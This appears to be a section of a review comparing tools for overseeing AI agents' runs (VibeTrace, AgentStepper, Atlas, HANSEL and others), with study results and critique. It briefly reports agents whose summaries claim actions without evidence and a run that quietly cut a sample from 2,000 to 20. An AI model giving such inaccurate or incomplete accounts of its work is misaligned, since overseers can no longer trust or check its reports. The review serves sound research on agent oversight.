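For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents before designing VibeTrace. Many distrusted agents' summaries, which often described actions without evidence that they had happened. VibeTrace therefore builds its graph from the actions that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, records as it works. It sorts them into 12 types, such as reading, searching, writing and running a command. Each action becomes a node with an icon, and arrows show the order of the actions and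 the dependencies between them.

Each request has its own tab, which contains a card for each subtask or subagent. Each card shows that part of the graph, with totals for time, tokens, cost and model calls. Slow actions have larger nodes, and failed actions are red. Users can hover over a node to see the call's arguments and output, or click it to jump to the matching place in the conversation.

Users can also go back to an earlier node and continue from there with a new instruction. VibeTrace keeps the abandoned branch in grey beside the new one so users can compare them. One participant disliked the visual style an agent had chosen for a meal-suggestion web app. He went back to the point just before the agent started building, which kept their earlier discussion of the features, and told it to settle the design first. The shop owner could likewise return to the fifth call, name the right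 settings file and keep the searches made before that call.

To test the graph, Yan and colleagues showed 20 people excerpts from real coding sessions and asked each of them ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Each person answered five questions with VibeTrace's graph and five with OpenCode's ordinary terminal output. They got 95 of 100 answers right with the graph, taking an average of 44 seconds per question, and 76 of 100 right with the terminal output, taking an average of 100 seconds.

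This is good evidence that the graph makes a known question easier to answer. It is weaker evidence that the graph helps people check the work, because someone asked where an error occurred already knows there is one. The averages also combine questions about errors with questions about what happened.

There is less evidence for redirecting a run. Eight experienced users gave VibeTrace a usability score of 85.9 out of 100, but the study didn't compare redirecting with an ordinary follow-up message. In a separate test, VibeTrace turned feedback on earlier runs into reusable instructions, and the agent then solved 68% of new tasks instead of 65%. That feedback came from a program with access to whether each solution was correct, so the result doesn't show that people would notice a run going wrong.

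### AgentStepper: two conversations and a commit history

AgentStepper is for developers who build agents and need to find faults in the harness. Hutter and Pradel (2026) modelled it on a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect what it is doing.

AgentStepper divides each round of the agent's loop into four messages. The harness's prompt and the model's reply appear in one column, and the tool call and its result in another. A second model summarizes each message in one sentence. It also receives the previous message so that it can leave out repeated text. Users can open any message in full, pause the run before or after it, and edit it to see how the agent responds.

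A third panel shows a commit history. After every tool call, AgentStepper saves any changes to the project's files as a commit, so users can see the diff for each step, including edits that the agent later reversed. A model writes the commit's title, but the diff comes directly from git.

Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in the study. Half used AgentStepper, and half read the raw logs in VS Code. They answered 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck repeating the same edit, then looked for the bugs behind two other failed runs.

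| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on questions about the run | 64% | 67% |
| Found the bug that kept edits from reaching the files | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the bug that kept the agent from connecting to a container | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

(Hutter and Pradel excluded one AgentStepper user from the bug tasks because that person already knew the agents involved.)

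The bug results are promising but very uncertain. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for each bug, which is hard to reconcile with such small counts. If four of the 11 people would have found a bug whichever tool they used, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AgentStepper group about 20% of the time.

The first bug does show how a different structure can help. A tool returned a success message although its edit never reached the files. The raw log contained the same false message, but in AgentStepper users could see from the recorded diffs that nothing had changed. They could check this without relying on what the agent or the tool reported.

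When answering questions about the run, AgentStepper users felt significantly more successful and reported less effort, but their median score was only three points higher. They examined finished runs, so the study didn't test whether pausing a run or editing its messages helps.

### Atlas: the paths an agent didn't take

Atlas, from the Allen Institute for AI, is for people who leave a research agent working for an hour or more and return to a finished run. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers, all of whom had trouble working out what their agents had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

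The research goal is at the root of the tree. Each node below it is one turn by the agent, which can include many tool calls. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its reasons. To save space, the zoomed-out view groups neighbouring ruled-out paths into one tile. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did and lists the papers, hypotheses and experiments involved. Users can open an experiment to inspect its code and results, or go to the full transcript.

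The agent writes these branches. In the instructions Suh and colleagues publish, it is told to record each decision along with any deferred or ruled-out alternatives. On some turns it is also told to list two or three deferred paths, unless only one path is plausible. The runs in the study averaged about 16 turns, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out ones, but the agent may have produced some of these options only because it had to list them.

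An option can be useful even if the agent never seriously considered it. Eight of the study's 14 participants treated the unpursued paths as possible next steps. One participant, noticing that the agent had tested only two of its hypotheses, chose two others for follow-up experiments.

For checking, a list of alternatives works much like the list of assumptions in the Magentic-UI study. The shop owner would probably notice the line "Ruled out: treating the timestamps as local time". But an agent that missed a second settings file couldn't list it as an alternative.

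Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and the agent completed a separate run for each question. The runs averaged 84 minutes. The researchers then spent about 20 minutes reviewing each run, using Atlas for one and an ordinary chat with a document viewer for the other. They traced the agent's decisions, looked for one they disagreed with and chose a next step.

| Participants' ratings (medians) | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
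|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions, out of 7 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the outputs, out of 7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 12.0 | 8.8 |

The ordinary chat log contained the same kinds of deferred and ruled-out paths, so the layout probably explains much of the difference in how well people felt they understood the decisions. The lower workload with Atlas is harder to interpret, because the runs people reviewed in the ordinary workspace happened to contain about a quarter more papers and other outputs (190 on average, compared with 151). Three participants found it easier to keep their place without Atlas.

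With Atlas, all 14 participants felt more confident about what to do next. Nobody checked whether they had understood the runs correctly, and Suh and colleagues say that their study doesn't establish any gain in verification accuracy. Better understanding could explain the confidence, but in the final Magentic-UI study people also became more confident in wrong answers they had accepted.

HANSEL, a prototype for checking web agents, takes the opposite approach and discards abandoned plans. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs and judged that people needed only about 25% of the steps to verify the answer. The prototype picks out the web pages that the answer depends on and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place. In a study, 14 people submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 attempts with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the agent's answer and source links. Both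 versions included the full list of steps. For correct answers, HANSEL reduced the average time from 168 to 130 seconds.

HANSEL removes abandoned paths, which suits a question with one right answer, such as which flat is cheapest. But a reader needs those paths to check whether a research agent considered other explanations.

### Can a summary hide the error it summarises?

A model that summarises a step can repeat the agent's mistake or leave out the detail that would reveal it. How serious this is depends on which parts of the display a model generates.

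| Display | Taken directly from the run | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | Actions, failures, time and cost | The agent's own messages |
| AgentStepper | Full messages and diffs | One-sentence summaries and commit titles |
| Atlas | The transcript, experiment code and results | Decisions, reasons and unpursued paths |

AgentStepper might summarize the shop owner's last test run as "The tests passed". That would be accurate, but the owner would have to open the full message to see "4 passed, 208 deselected". The commit history wouldn't help, because running tests doesn't normally change the project's files. Hutter and Pradel didn't measure how often their summaries leave out such details.

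Splitting a run into smaller summaries may reduce the problem. Six people used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is probably because a description of one turn has room for a failure that a summary of the whole run omits. But smaller summaries wouldn't have exposed the sample of 20 instead of 2,000 unless the agent had recorded the limit as a decision.

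VibeTrace avoids this problem in the graph, but users can still rely on a summary instead. One participant asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results on a web page. The graph showed three red nodes. He opened the first and found that a search service had briefly refused requests, which did no lasting harm. After looking at the other two, he relied on the summary in the final node for their cause instead of tracing it through the graph. According to the summary, the agent had no tool for writing files, which fits the errors.

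A node turns red only when a tool call fails. In the shop owner's run, the agent read the wrong settings file and ran 4 tests, and these calls all succeeded. All 12 nodes would therefore look normal, and the owner would have to hover over the right ones to find either problem.

A model can also make mistakes in the structure itself. In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model does scientific research while another draws the graph. Across seven research projects, experts judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links to be correct. Some of the wrong links made independent lines of work look as if one had led to the other. The graph-drawing model also sometimes left experiments unconnected to the final report, so a reader could conclude that the report had ignored them.

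### Runs with hundreds of steps

A better structure should help most with long runs, but none of these studies tested whether people can find an error in a complete run with hundreds of steps. VibeTrace's participants saw only excerpts. AgentStepper still shows a list in time order, and at four messages per round, a run with 200 tool calls would produce about 800 one-sentence summaries.

Atlas was used on the longest work, and its tree stays fairly small because each node covers a whole turn. One run in the study produced 40 experiments and found 207 papers. The tree for that run still had 49 deferred and 10 ruled-out options, and a user looking for one faulty experiment would have to decide which branch to open.

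*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) used fixed rules instead of a model to turn 3,973 coding runs into graphs. Logs averaging 35,664 lines became graphs averaging about 35 nodes. Repeated actions share one node, which users can click to read each occurrence in full.

That comparison makes the runs sound longer than they were. Merging repeated actions shrank the graphs by about 15% on average, which implies only around 40 actions per run before merging. Most of the log's length came from the text attached to those actions, so the graphs don't show how well the layout would work with 400 different actions.

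Merging does make loops easy to spot. Five people used the graphs and a text viewer to search sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a very long output. They completed 21 of 25 searches correctly with the graphs and 2 of 25 with the text viewer. Everyone used the text viewer first, and the searches suited a visual display, as Jyu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that reads the wrong file once doesn't create a pattern like a repeated command or a very long output.

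More detail can make a graph unwieldy. *TraceView* (2026), a viewer for agents that repair programs, has a compact view of the steps and a detailed one that splits each step into a thought, an action and a result. In the detailed view, 200 steps would become 600 nodes.

Automatic links may also become less reliable as runs grow. Gao and colleagues' graphs had about five to just over 20 nodes, yet the model sometimes attached a new branch to the wrong place after a long stretch of work. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs the dependencies between tool calls from ordinary logs, but its developers haven't yet tested it on very long traces.

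### Why the Magentic-UI flowchart did worse

These results look much better than those for the flowchart in the Magentic-UI study, where people caught only 39% of wrong answers. The main difference is the task. VibeTrace's participants answered specific questions about an excerpt, and AgentStepper's searched for a bug in a run they knew had failed, while the flowchart's users had to decide whether anything was wrong.

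Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based the flowchart's nodes on the agent's account, even when it was false. VibeTrace instead shows the recorded actions and marks the failed ones, and AgentStepper's commit history can contradict a tool's success message. Both can therefore reveal problems the agent never mentioned.

Another difference is that VibeTrace and AgentStepper were compared with raw terminal output and logs, which are hard to read, while the flowchart was compared with the cited summary and the checklist. VibeTrace might also do poorly against a short list of assumptions, because its graph of the shop owner's run would look as reasonable as a flowchart.
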